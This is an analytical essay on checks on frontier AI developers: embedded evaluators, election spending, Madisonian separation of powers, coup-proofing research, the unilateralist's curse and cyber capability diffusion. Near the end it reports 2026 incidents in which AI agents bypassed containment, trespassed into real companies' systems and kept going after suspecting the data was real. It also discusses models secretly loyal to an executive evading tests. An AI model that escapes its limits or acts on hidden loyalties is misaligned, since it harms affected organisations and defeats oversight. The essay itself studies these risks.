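The table summarises the arrangements, drawing on Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

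| Developer and evaluator | What the evaluator does | What it may see or publish |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, METR | Six staff assess models, incidents and safety practices | Broadly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture; publishes without approval, subject to narrow redactions |
| Anthropic, SecureBio | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
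| OpenAI, Apollo Research | Six staff spend four months checking whether models try to subvert their own safeguards | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| OpenAI, METR | Looks for misbehaviour in one very large training run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; OpenAI and METR have yet to settle the scope of a further study |
| OpenAI, Transluce | Spends six weeks reviewing the company's alignment tests | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
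| OpenAI, Goodfire | Monitors and debugs training runs | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI has so far done less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read its internal Slack messages, and that Apollo's staff must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with any employee it hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticizes the company for also approving the members of some of the teams. Mowshowitz thinks the work is worthwhile but points out that none of the evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows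 its own safety rules.

In October OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). If staff become afraid to talk, evaluators will learn less, however much formal access they have.

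Rivalry probably explains how quickly Altman matched the promise. OpenAI's conduct was slower to match, and rivalry explains less of it, because OpenAI was also under pressure from the Hugging Face attack and a federal investigation, and the White House accord committed it to independent assessments. By the time OpenAI announced its evaluators, California had also sued it. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lone developer under the same pressure might also have admitted some evaluators. But critics could compare OpenAI's terms with Anthropic's, and without a competitor OpenAI could have claimed that deeper access was impractical.

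### Spending on the 2026 midterm elections

The companies' leaders and investors also compete to influence the people who write the rules. Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI policy in the November 2026 midterm elections. The figures below come mainly from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

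| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules that override state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Prominent backers | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei and other advocates of AI safety |
| Total spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| The New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for him |
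| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Stan cites a lower total of $79 million, from a tracker that covers only House and Senate seats, but the networks also spent on state races. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei himself gave Public First $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that none of it went to elections. That condition keeps Anthropic's name off campaign advertisements, but the donation may let other donors put more of their money into them.

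Bores had co-written New York's AI safety law, and his Democratic primary accounted for $21.3 million of the $50.7 million that Sledge counts for all primaries. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. By late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's affiliates then spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, and she lost. Leading the Future's high success rate comes largely from backing candidates in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs pad their records the same way, so that lawmakers will fear them.

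Without Public First, no comparable industry money would have opposed Leading the Future, and lawmakers would have had more reason to fear it. But Bores lost despite the rival money, and public opinion may have mattered more than either network. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Democrats won widely on election night for many reasons, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of any one donor.

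After the Bores race, OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million to Leading the Future. Employees who could quickly find work at Anthropic are harder to ignore, though the sources don't show that anyone threatened to leave.

Rivalry among developers didn't limit their total election spending. Musk, who controls xAI, spent more than $445 million on the elections, nearly four times as much as the two networks together. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that about $224 million of this went to Texas, where Democrats won almost every statewide race. Voters stopped him there, and no other developer came close to matching his spending. Money can still delay regulation, because most laws need 60 votes in the Senate and a donor who wants no regulation has to win over only 41 senators.

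### Where rivals act alike and customers can't leave

The developers share some interests. Reuters found that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought considerable control over what outside evaluators could publish, because each feared losing trade secrets. An evaluator could therefore meet the same refusal at both companies without any agreement between them. The October agreement suggests that Anthropic later gave way. Both super PAC networks also promote AI, and they argued over safety rules rather than over how much power the companies' leaders should have. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the Frontier Model Forum to share safety research. The forum is useful, but it also gives them a regular place to settle on common positions.

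Customers can usually change developers. Microsoft began offering Claude in its office software in 2025, despite its large investment in OpenAI. But switching takes time. The Pentagon needed months to phase out Claude even with replacements ready. A developer can also force a switch by withdrawing access. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, an AI coding company, less than five days' notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy it. Windsurf steered its users towards Google's models and looked for other suppliers of Claude. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, some users begged for the old model because nobody else sold it. OpenAI restored it for paying customers.

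Many of the people a developer can harm are not its customers. Hugging Face couldn't protect itself from OpenAI's agents by taking its business elsewhere. Sharma and Monalisa argue in The Indian Express that governments increasingly exercise their authority through privately built systems, which citizens can neither see into nor influence. A traveller whom an AI system flags at a border can't choose a different border agency, and would still have no say in the system if the agency changed suppliers.

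### What would hold back a developer that wanted power

Losing customers hurts a developer that needs revenue, but a faction that expected to control the government within months could accept the loss. Price competition therefore does almost nothing to stop such a faction directly.

Staff who can leave are a much stronger constraint, because a plotter needs their labour and has to worry about what they will tell their next employer. That constraint weakens as AI takes over more of the research, and it did not help OpenAI's directors even when people did nearly all the work. A rival's lawsuit can uncover a plot, but it is slow. Musk waited 27 months for a verdict, and the jury decided only that he had sued too late. Campaign spending by opponents can constrain leaders who need new laws, but it has little effect on those who already have the president's support.

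Evaluators inside the company could notice an attempt to seize power in time, if they have wide access and can publish without permission. METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes closer to binding leaders who want power than anything else rivalry has helped bring about. It is voluntary, and Anthropic's leaders could end it, though ending it abruptly would itself be a warning. At OpenAI, Apollo is investigating whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. A test for this might miss a model secretly loyal to the chief executive, because the model would be carrying out the intentions of the person in charge.

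## What separated powers and divided armed forces show

METR's staff can inspect Anthropic only because Anthropic's leaders let them in. James Madison worried about the same weakness in government, since officials who accept a limit can later ignore it. In several of the Federalist essays, written in 1787 and 1788 to win support for the proposed Constitution, he explained how self-interest could lead each part of the government to hold the others to their limits. The case for many AI developers resembles his argument, but the branches in his plan had powers over one another that no company has over its rivals.

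### What Madison argued

In Federalist 10, Madison defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, who share a passion or interest opposed to other people's rights or to the lasting interests of the community. He thought governments could prevent factions only by destroying liberty or by giving everyone the same opinions, so they should limit the harm factions do. Voting can defeat a minority faction but not a majority one. Madison's remedy was a large republic, with so many different interests that a majority would seldom share a motive to oppress anyone. Even if a majority did, its members would struggle to discover their own strength and act together.

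This works well against a plot that needs many participants, such as a secret cartel of AI developers, which is harder to arrange the more companies have to join. But Madison relied on elections to defeat minority factions, and a chief executive with an obedient AI workforce is a minority faction that wouldn't need anybody's vote. There are also only about five main American developers, whereas Madison was counting on farmers, merchants, manufacturers, creditors and many others across thirteen states. He also didn't think larger numbers were always better. In the same essay he wrote that a legislature needs enough members to guard against "the cabals of a few" but not so many that it suffers "the confusion of a multitude".

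Opponents of the Constitution complained that it mixed the branches' powers, for example by giving the Senate a say in appointments. Madison answered in Federalist 47 that tyranny means all legislative, executive and judicial power "in the same hands", and that some overlap is harmless. Britain's king could reject laws and appoint judges, yet Montesquieu, the French theorist whom the critics quoted, had admired the British system.

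In Federalist 48, Madison argued that the branches need some hold over one another, because written limits, which he called "parchment barriers", won't stop a determined branch. Virginia's constitution, for example, declared the three branches separate, but the governor and judges depended on the legislature for their pay, and some of them for their jobs, and the legislature increasingly did their work. Madison quoted Thomas Jefferson, a former governor of the state, who wrote of the legislature that 173 despots "would surely be as oppressive as one". Similarly, AI developers that all took orders from one person would offer no more protection than a single developer, however many there were.

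Madison (1788) argued in *The Federalist 51* that keeping powers separate requires giving each branch the "constitutional means, and personal motives" to resist the others. The means are legal powers, such as the president's veto. The motives come from ambition, because a senator who lets the president take over the Senate's work loses importance. Each branch also needs pay that the others don't control, or its independence is "merely nominal".

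Madison accepted that the branches couldn't all be equally strong. He expected the elected legislature to dominate, so he wanted to divide it into two chambers and strengthen the president. But he distrusted an absolute veto, which a president might be too timid to use in ordinary times and might abuse in a crisis. The Constitution therefore lets Congress override the president's veto by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. The state governments add a second layer of protection because they can resist the federal government from outside.

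### Testing developers against the design

| What the design needs | Branches of the US government | Frontier AI developers in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to resist | Officials lose power when another branch takes it | Companies lose customers, staff and influence when a rival dominates |
| A way to block | Vetoes, budget votes, court rulings | A company can withhold only its own products and services |
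| A way to inspect | Congress can subpoena documents and witnesses | Rivals can test what a company sells or agrees to show them |
| Pay the others don't control | Congress can't cut judges' pay, or change a president's during his term | Several developers rent computers from competitors |
| A duty to the public | An oath to support the Constitution; elections for Congress and the president | Mainly duties to shareholders |
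| No way to merge | The Constitution keeps the branches apart | Owners can sell one developer to another |

Developers come closest to Madison's design in their motive to check one another. Anthropic has published criticisms of OpenAI's models and Musk has sued OpenAI, which shows that companies will expose one another when it helps them. But an ambitious chief executive can also gain by joining the winner. Unlike a branch of government, a developer can be sold to a rival, and OpenAI's board discussed a merger with Anthropic in 2023.

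OpenAI and Anthropic are a partial exception on duty because they are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so it gives no legal recourse to someone harmed by a faction using Anthropic's models.

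Congress could give developers powers over one another, but a veto would be a bad choice. If OpenAI could stop Anthropic from training a model, it would be tempted to do so whenever Anthropic was about to overtake it. Madison's fear that a president would misuse an absolute veto applies more strongly to a competitor that would profit from misusing it. A right to inspect would be safer, particularly if the inspecting company had to report what it learned to a court or a congressional committee. Developers would then help the branches of government do their own checking, which is a more modest role than acting as branches themselves.

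### When one party holds every branch

In 2006 the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in the Harvard Law Review that the branches of the US government seldom behave as Madison expected, because he hadn't foreseen national parties. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its members in Congress have little reason to resist the president, since they usually gain more from his success than from defending Congress. One party has held both more often than not since 1832, according to NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*. Levinson and Pildes also doubted that courts could make up for this, since judges tend to approve presidential actions that Congress has authorised or quietly accepted, and they concluded that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary".

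Their evidence was mainly historical, and later history has partly supported them. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* points out that Watergate, the Church Committee's investigation of domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings all took place when Democrats controlled at least one chamber of Congress and a Republican was president. Politicians of the president's party sometimes matter too, as in 1974, when Republican leaders told Nixon he no longer had the votes to survive. Cass Sunstein, then at the University of Chicago, praised the article but thought it might overstate its thesis in places. He mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who had tried, without much success, to protect Congress's powers from a Republican president.

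Divided government doesn't guarantee resistance either. Elinson, a legal scholar, argues in *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020) that disagreement within a party matters as much as disagreement between parties. The paper's example is from Trump's first term, when divisions among the Democrats who controlled the House delayed their impeachment inquiry for many months and narrowed the charges.

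Anthropic's case is a recent test of the claim about courts. Republicans held the presidency and Congress throughout 2026, yet Judge Lin ruled against the government, which counts against the strongest version of the argument. However, the appeals court, which has more authority, then deferred to the Pentagon on the other statute. Party explains some of this, since President Biden appointed Lin and President Trump appointed both judges in the appellate majority. But a Republican president also appointed Henderson, who dissented.

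The equivalent of divided government among developers depends on who the captor is. Commercial rivalry is enough to motivate developers to resist insiders who take over a competitor. If the captor is a president, that rivalry can work in his favour, as OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon showed. A company in that position has the same incentive as a member of Congress from the president's party, because both do better when he succeeds.

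Several developers can check a president only if at least one capable developer has leaders who expect to be worse off if he wins and who can survive without his favour. That developer must also be united enough to act. Five companies whose owners all supported the president, or all needed the same contract, would be as unlikely to resist him as a Congress controlled by his party. Political differences between developers may therefore protect the public more than competition on price does. In 2026, for example, OpenAI's president backed one political network and Anthropic backed its opponent. Such differences could vanish, though, if a government became so powerful that every company wanted to be on its side.

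Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party in Congress some of the majority's oversight tools, because it has the motive to investigate a president but usually can't issue subpoenas. A similar reform for AI would give legal protection to whichever developer is out of favour, such as a right to keep its rented computers while it challenges an order in court. Importantly, the developer could use this right without the consent of the president or his friends in the industry.

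### The Digital Gorilla

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, apply the separation of powers directly to AI. They argue that some AI systems are now a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and companies. They count an entity as an actor if others have to adjust to what it does, treat its outputs as decisions and can't easily get around it. One example is a fraud-detection system whose warning leads a bank to freeze a customer's account. They don't claim that such systems are conscious or deserve rights.

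One proposal sorts power into five kinds. Economic power allocates money and other resources, epistemic power controls information, and narrative power shapes how people interpret it. Authority rests on people accepting someone's right to command, and physical power rests on force. Under the proposal, people would watch for any one actor gaining too much of any kind, then strengthen whoever can push back. Some powers would be spread out to leave room for experiment, and others would be held centrally to prevent catastrophe.

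Several of their proposals would supply what developers lack. Independent oversight bodies with subpoena power could inspect a developer without its permission. Communities could veto an AI system after an impact assessment, much as some can reject building projects. Organisations that use AI would owe the people it affects a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of loyalty stronger than the obligation public benefit corporations have.

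The oversight body would help most against insiders at a company and much less against a president who could replace its members. In March 2025, Trump dismissed the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress had designed to be independent. A local veto could keep an AI system out of a city's police force but not out of the army. The duty of loyalty would let people sue, but someone could seize power long before a court ruled.

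Their proposal for sunset clauses is better suited to preventing capture. Legal authority for an AI system to make decisions would expire unless legislators renewed it, as emergency powers do in some countries. A faction would need a new vote to keep that authority in place, whereas normally its opponents need a vote to remove it. The clause wouldn't stop a leader who ignored it, but it would set a date after which soldiers, officials and judges could see that he was breaking the law.

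Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also want open-source, public and private developers to compete. They justify this partly by citing the antitrust policy of Franklin Roosevelt's government, which they describe as an effort to keep private companies from gaining something close to a state's power. This mixture would probably be harder to capture than the same number of private companies. A public laboratory doesn't depend on investors, though it does depend on the government, and a widely copied open model doesn't depend on any one supplier.

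A more basic problem is that their framework counts ways of influencing or weakening another actor as checks. In its table of how the actors restrain one another, companies check the state by lobbying, donating to politicians and capturing regulators. AI checks the state by moving faster than regulation and spreading misinformation, and the state checks AI by means that include nationalising it. Madison's checks were lawful powers to block a particular abuse, and the other side would have to respect them. Under the looser meaning, a company that corrupts its regulator looks like part of a healthy balance.

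Treating AI as a separate actor also obscures capture. An AI system secretly loyal to a general adds to his power and isn't a fourth party that could restrain him. The framework fits better when nobody is clearly directing the system. In 2020, the British government used an algorithm to assign exam grades, saw that it marked down pupils from disadvantaged schools, and dropped it after a public outcry. People could still withdraw the authority they had given the algorithm, whereas a faction that had captured frontier AI would be trying to make that impossible.

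Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues accept that their design could turn into "governance theater", in which committees multiply and decisions stall. They recommend small, powerful central bodies and say that temporary centralisation may be necessary when AI advances quickly. But a short lead could become decisive in such a period, so a faction would have the most to gain from taking over the central body then. Sunset clauses would reduce this danger if legislators could still refuse to renew the arrangement.

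Madison's design also assumes that the people doing the checking are about as capable as the people they check. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) considers a case where this is no longer true, in which a superintelligent AI has limited authority to govern. He tests the arrangement against six requirements, including accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the system, and freedom from arbitrary power, and finds that it fails four. He also finds that safeguards which work separately among people start to fail together, which engineers call a common-cause failure, because they all require overseers who understand what the system is doing.

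Rost writes about an AI that governs, but the result also applies to a faction whose AI is much better than everyone else's. A congressional committee, a court and an inspector would all rely on the same inferior tools to find out what the faction had done. Having three bodies would then add less protection than it appears to, and a rival developer with an AI comparable to the faction's might be more useful to them than another committee.

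### Rival armies as a safeguard

In Federalist 46, Madison also estimated that the United States could support a standing army of at most 25,000 or 30,000 men, and that the state governments could oppose it with a militia of nearly half a million. His argument that the states could match a federal army depended on both sides fighting with human soldiers.

Many rulers have protected themselves by dividing their armed forces. This practice, called counterbalancing, keeps rival armed bodies, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force, outside the regular army so that no one commander can seize the state. In a 1999 article on coup-proofing, James Quinlivan of RAND studied how Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria did this. All three built a parallel army, gave sensitive posts to relatives or members of loyal tribes or sects, and ran overlapping security agencies that watched the army and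 one another. They also spent heavily on these forces.

The Saudi National Guard recruits from tribes with long-standing ties to the royal family and doesn't answer to the defence ministry. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein expanded the Republican Guard as a counterweight to the army, then created a Special Republican Guard because he didn't fully trust the first one. In Syria, the counterweight became a threat. When President Hafez al-Assad fell ill in late 1983, his brother Rifaat, who commanded the force that guarded the capital, moved it into position to take over. Assad probably kept power because he had more than one counterweight. Other loyal units faced Rifaat down, and Assad recovered, sent his brother abroad and reduced the force.

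Quinlivan's regimes all lasted for decades, but three successful cases can't show how often the method works. The political scientist Erica De Bruin collected data on security forces in 110 countries over about fifty years. She compared coup attempts in countries with and without counterweights, and examined 16 attempts in detail to see why they succeeded or failed. *Preventing Coups d’état* (De Bruin 2018) presents the main results, which she expanded in a 2020 book.

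De Bruin found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed where rulers had counterbalanced the army with other security forces, but plotters were no less likely to try. Attempts became more likely in the year after a government created a new security force. In an earlier version of the research, she described counterbalancing as frequently backfiring, according to Hamilton College's *De Bruin Presents on Coups and Civil War*.

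De Bruin tested two explanations for why coup attempts fail. Counterweights might make it harder for plotters to coordinate, because officers in separate organisations seldom meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Or they might give some soldiers a reason to fight, because a new regime would probably disband the old ruler's guard. In the 16 cases, 12 of which failed, the reason to fight mattered much more. In Kenya in 1982, for instance, air force rebels seized Nairobi's radio station and announced that they had overthrown President Daniel arap Moi, but loyal army units and a paramilitary police force defeated them within hours.

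The finding about new forces is less certain. Creating a rival force might anger officers into attempting a coup, or a ruler might create one because he already expects a coup. De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't separate these explanations, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. The type of force also seems to matter. She found a higher risk of a coup attempt in the year after the creation of a popular militia or intelligence service, but no statistically significant effect for presidential guards or militarised police.

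Her case studies don't fit that result neatly. Kwame Nkrumah built up a presidential guard in Ghana, and the army and police overthrew him in 1966 while he was abroad. Modibo Keïta built a militia in Mali and lost power to the army in 1968. Fidel Castro in Cuba and Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone relied on paramilitary police and stayed in power. Four rulers are too few to show which kind of force is safest, and the lack of a significant effect doesn't prove that presidential guards are harmless.

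Other specialists are less impressed by counterbalancing. A reviewer for the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) wrote that their own research also gave little reason to think it prevents coups, and wanted De Bruin to compare her measure with older ones. Timing may explain some of the variation in results. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) studies how dictators divide their forces without provoking the army, building on findings that success depends on when they do it.

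A ruler's risk of losing power in a coup is the chance of an attempt multiplied by the chance that it succeeds. Nearly half of attempts succeed. As an illustration, if a country has a 4 percent chance of an attempt each year and half succeed, the yearly risk is 2 percent. A counterweight that cuts the success rate to a third lowers the risk to about 1.3 percent, as long as attempts stay equally common. The ruler is worse off only if the yearly chance of an attempt rises above 6 percent. A dangerous first year could therefore be worth accepting for a force that lasts twenty years, but not for one that the next ruler will disband.

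Another drawback, De Bruin found, is that armed counterweights make coup attempts more likely to lead to civil war, though few attempts do. In the Dominican Republic, a 1963 coup was bloodless, but one in 1965 turned into a civil war. Soldiers who resist a coup may win quickly or only prolong the fighting.

### How far developers resemble presidential guards

Rival developers most resemble guard units in their reason to resist a takeover. A guard fights because it expects to lose its position under a new regime, and a rival developer could expect a captor to shut it down, buy it or take its chips. De Bruin's evidence suggests that this expectation protects a government more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot does. People who favour many developers should therefore care less about how many companies a plotter would have to recruit than about whether the others would be sure to lose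 if he won. A captor might weaken their resolve by promising to leave them alone, but they would have little reason to believe him, because nobody could hold him to the promise once he had overwhelming power.

The danger of creating new armed forces may also apply to AI developers. If Congress voted to build up several competitors to a dominant developer, or to make that developer sell its weights, the company's leaders would know that their advantage was about to shrink. Most would respond with lobbying and legal challenges, but leaders already considering a seizure of power would have a reason to act before the measure took effect. This is a reason to keep several developers while they exist, rather than try to recreate them after one has pulled ahead, and to adopt rules that take effect quickly.

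Developers are much weaker than guards in one respect, because they have no soldiers. Kenya's paramilitary police could retake a radio station, but OpenAI could at most help someone else retake one. A developer with enough robots and hacking ability might resist directly, but it would then be a private army, and the public would need protection from it.

De Bruin and Quinlivan also measure success differently, by whether the ruler stays in power, and many of the rulers they study were dictators. Their evidence is therefore most relevant when generals or company insiders try to overthrow a legitimate government. If the president is the one seizing power, the same evidence suggests that counterbalancing would help him. Saddam's guards protected him from officers who might have removed him, and a president with several obedient AI suppliers would similarly be safe from a refusal by any one of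 them.

Most of the evidence also comes from countries where coups were a recurring danger. In an interview in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said she never expected anyone to think her book relevant to the United States. American soldiers' loyalty to democratic institutions might matter more than rivalry between organisations.

Finally, coups are hard to miss. When tanks appear outside the palace or a stranger reads an announcement on the radio, the guard knows that it has to choose a side. A rival developer might get no such warning. If a chief executive had secretly made the army's AI models loyal to him, his competitors could have strong reasons to resist and still do nothing, because they wouldn't know it had happened.

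## The objection from misuse

Some of the worst uses of AI don't require a faction to plot inside a developer, as a secret loyalty does. A model that can find software flaws or suggest changes to a virus helps honest customers, but it would also help a criminal gang or a hostile government. The risk of proliferation is therefore a serious reason to want fewer developers.

A dangerous capability can escape from a developer if weak safeguards let customers misuse it, the developer publishes the model's weights, or a thief copies them. A single escape may be enough to make the capability permanently available, so the risk to everyone depends largely on the least careful developer, however careful the others are.

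Adding developers creates more chances for at least one to make a mistake, even if all of them are equally careful. Developers also disagree about what is dangerous, and a larger group is more likely to include one whose judgement is badly wrong.

### The most optimistic developer decides

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants the best for all and acts only if they think the step would do more good than harm. A harmful step will still be taken if even one member misjudges it, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic member, an effect they call the unilateralist's curse. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859, when many other people could have done so and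 hadn't.

In their model, the step has a true value V, which is negative if it does harm. Each member estimates V with a random error, and F(x) is the chance that the error is less than x. The chance that one member mistakes a harmful step for a good one is

p = 1 − F(−V)

and the chance that at least one of n members does so is

P = 1 − F(−V)ⁿ

Suppose several developers are each deciding whether to release a powerful hacking tool. Their errors follow a bell curve, and V is measured in units of a typical error (one standard deviation). If V is −1, F(1) is about 0.84, so each developer has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the release is a good idea. The table shows what happens as more developers can act alone.

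| Developers | Harmful release happens (V = −1) | Very harmful release happens (V = −2) | Useful release never happens (V = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 16% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% | 3% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.01% |

With five developers, a harmful release is more likely than not. The last column shows that adding developers also makes it less likely that a useful tool is wrongly held back, which would happen 16 percent of the time with a lone project and almost never with five developers.

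The model assumes the errors are independent. Real developers share staff and methods, so five of them might behave more like two or three. The model also assumes that no developer has a selfish reason to release the tool. A company that expects to make money from a release will probably overrate the tool. If every developer overrated it by half a unit, the chance of release would rise from 16 to 31 percent with one developer and from 58 to 84 percent with five. Competition may push their estimates up further.

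Careful people can correct for the curse. Somebody who is inclined to act when nobody else has should suspect that their estimate of the action's value is too high. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, under some simple assumptions, each member of a group of two should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each member of a group of four only if it is above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw in any group, including groups whose members reason well. That is right, but it offers limited reassurance here, because a developer can't make its rivals reason well.

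If the five developers in the example voted on the release and followed the majority, the harmful tool would get out only about 3 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for a single project, because at least three developers would have to make the same mistake. So in this model the danger comes from letting each developer act alone. Scientists have managed something similar without a law. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines the next February. But a single developer who ignores the vote can still release the tool.

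The unilateralist's curse can also help guard against capture. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that history would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* puts much more weight on that point than they do. The case for many developers depends on people like Ellsberg, since only one rival has to speak up when a faction captures a developer. Having more developers makes such a warning more likely, just as it makes a reckless release more likely. But a company can withdraw a mistaken accusation, even if it perhaps can't undo all the damage, while it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded.

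### Four developers and one contractor

In 2026, AI systems from four of the five main American developers broke into the computers of real organisations during research or security tests. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI's agents bypassed the limits meant to contain them when they attacked Hugging Face and ran code on 41 of its production machines. OpenAI admitted that it had missed warning signs in the preceding weeks, and later notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected. Google, Meta and Anthropic blamed test environments mistakenly left connected to the internet.

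Much of this goes back to Irregular, an Israeli security contractor that ran tests for all four developers, including OpenAI, in which models reached real systems. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that nobody had set up the isolation controls as intended, and that the fix took less than a day.

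The models behaved differently once they were outside their test environments. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* reports that Google's Gemini got into three companies and, by Google's account, stopped each time when it recognised that the systems were real. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that it had reached a real company's data. OpenAI's model wrongly assumed that it was still in a simulation. Meta's model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Similar mistakes in the test set-up led to different amounts of trespassing, which is some evidence that safeguards are uneven. The evidence is thin, though, because there were few incidents, the targets differed, and much of what outsiders know comes from the companies themselves.

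The companies also differed in what they told the public. Irregular notified the companies in late July. Anthropic disclosed its incidents within days, Meta confirmed its own in early August, and Google said nothing until journalists asked in mid-September. Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether other clients had the same problem (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular regards all four cases as a single issue.

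Critics can fairly say that four developers put four hacking models on the open internet, while a single project would have put out only one. But a single project might have hired the same contractor, and merging the developers would not have prevented the mistake. Having several developers also made the mistake easier to discover, because once Anthropic had named Irregular, reporters knew to ask about its other clients. Google said nothing for seven weeks, which suggests that a lone project might also have stayed silent if nobody had known to ask.

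Contractors deserve more attention than they usually get in this debate. Sequoia Capital, which invested in Irregular, praised the "unprecedented access" it gained by working inside the leading developers. A careless or corrupt contractor with that kind of access can weaken several careful developers at once, so the least careful organisation that sets the risk for everyone may not be a developer at all. (xAI is the only one of the main five missing from these reports. That could mean its tests were safer, or that it looked less hard for trouble.)

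### How soon dangerous capabilities reach everyone

Many dangerous capabilities eventually reach the public through open-weight models, whichever closed developer had them first. The best measurements of this are for hacking. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, compared open and closed models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It used 70 short tasks, from novice to expert level, and a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and about as well on the network attack as a closed model from almost seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

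The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* cites an estimate of 5.7 months for the lag, from a study by the research firm Lyptus. This is close to Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months.

Half a year can still be a large gap when hacking ability improves quickly. CAISI, the American counterpart of AISI, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. In July the two institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and reached much the same conclusion (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). But Kimi K3 was ahead of GLM-5.2, and its safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

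On some tests, the gap between open and restricted models is small. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* describes trials by the testing company Vals on simulated corporate networks. An open DeepSeek model completed 73 percent of the tasks, against 81 percent for a cybersecurity model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. An attack cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

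OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, they should match it between January and April 2027. AISI warns against this kind of projection because its results don't show whether open models can reproduce the unusually large jumps that closed models made in spring 2026.

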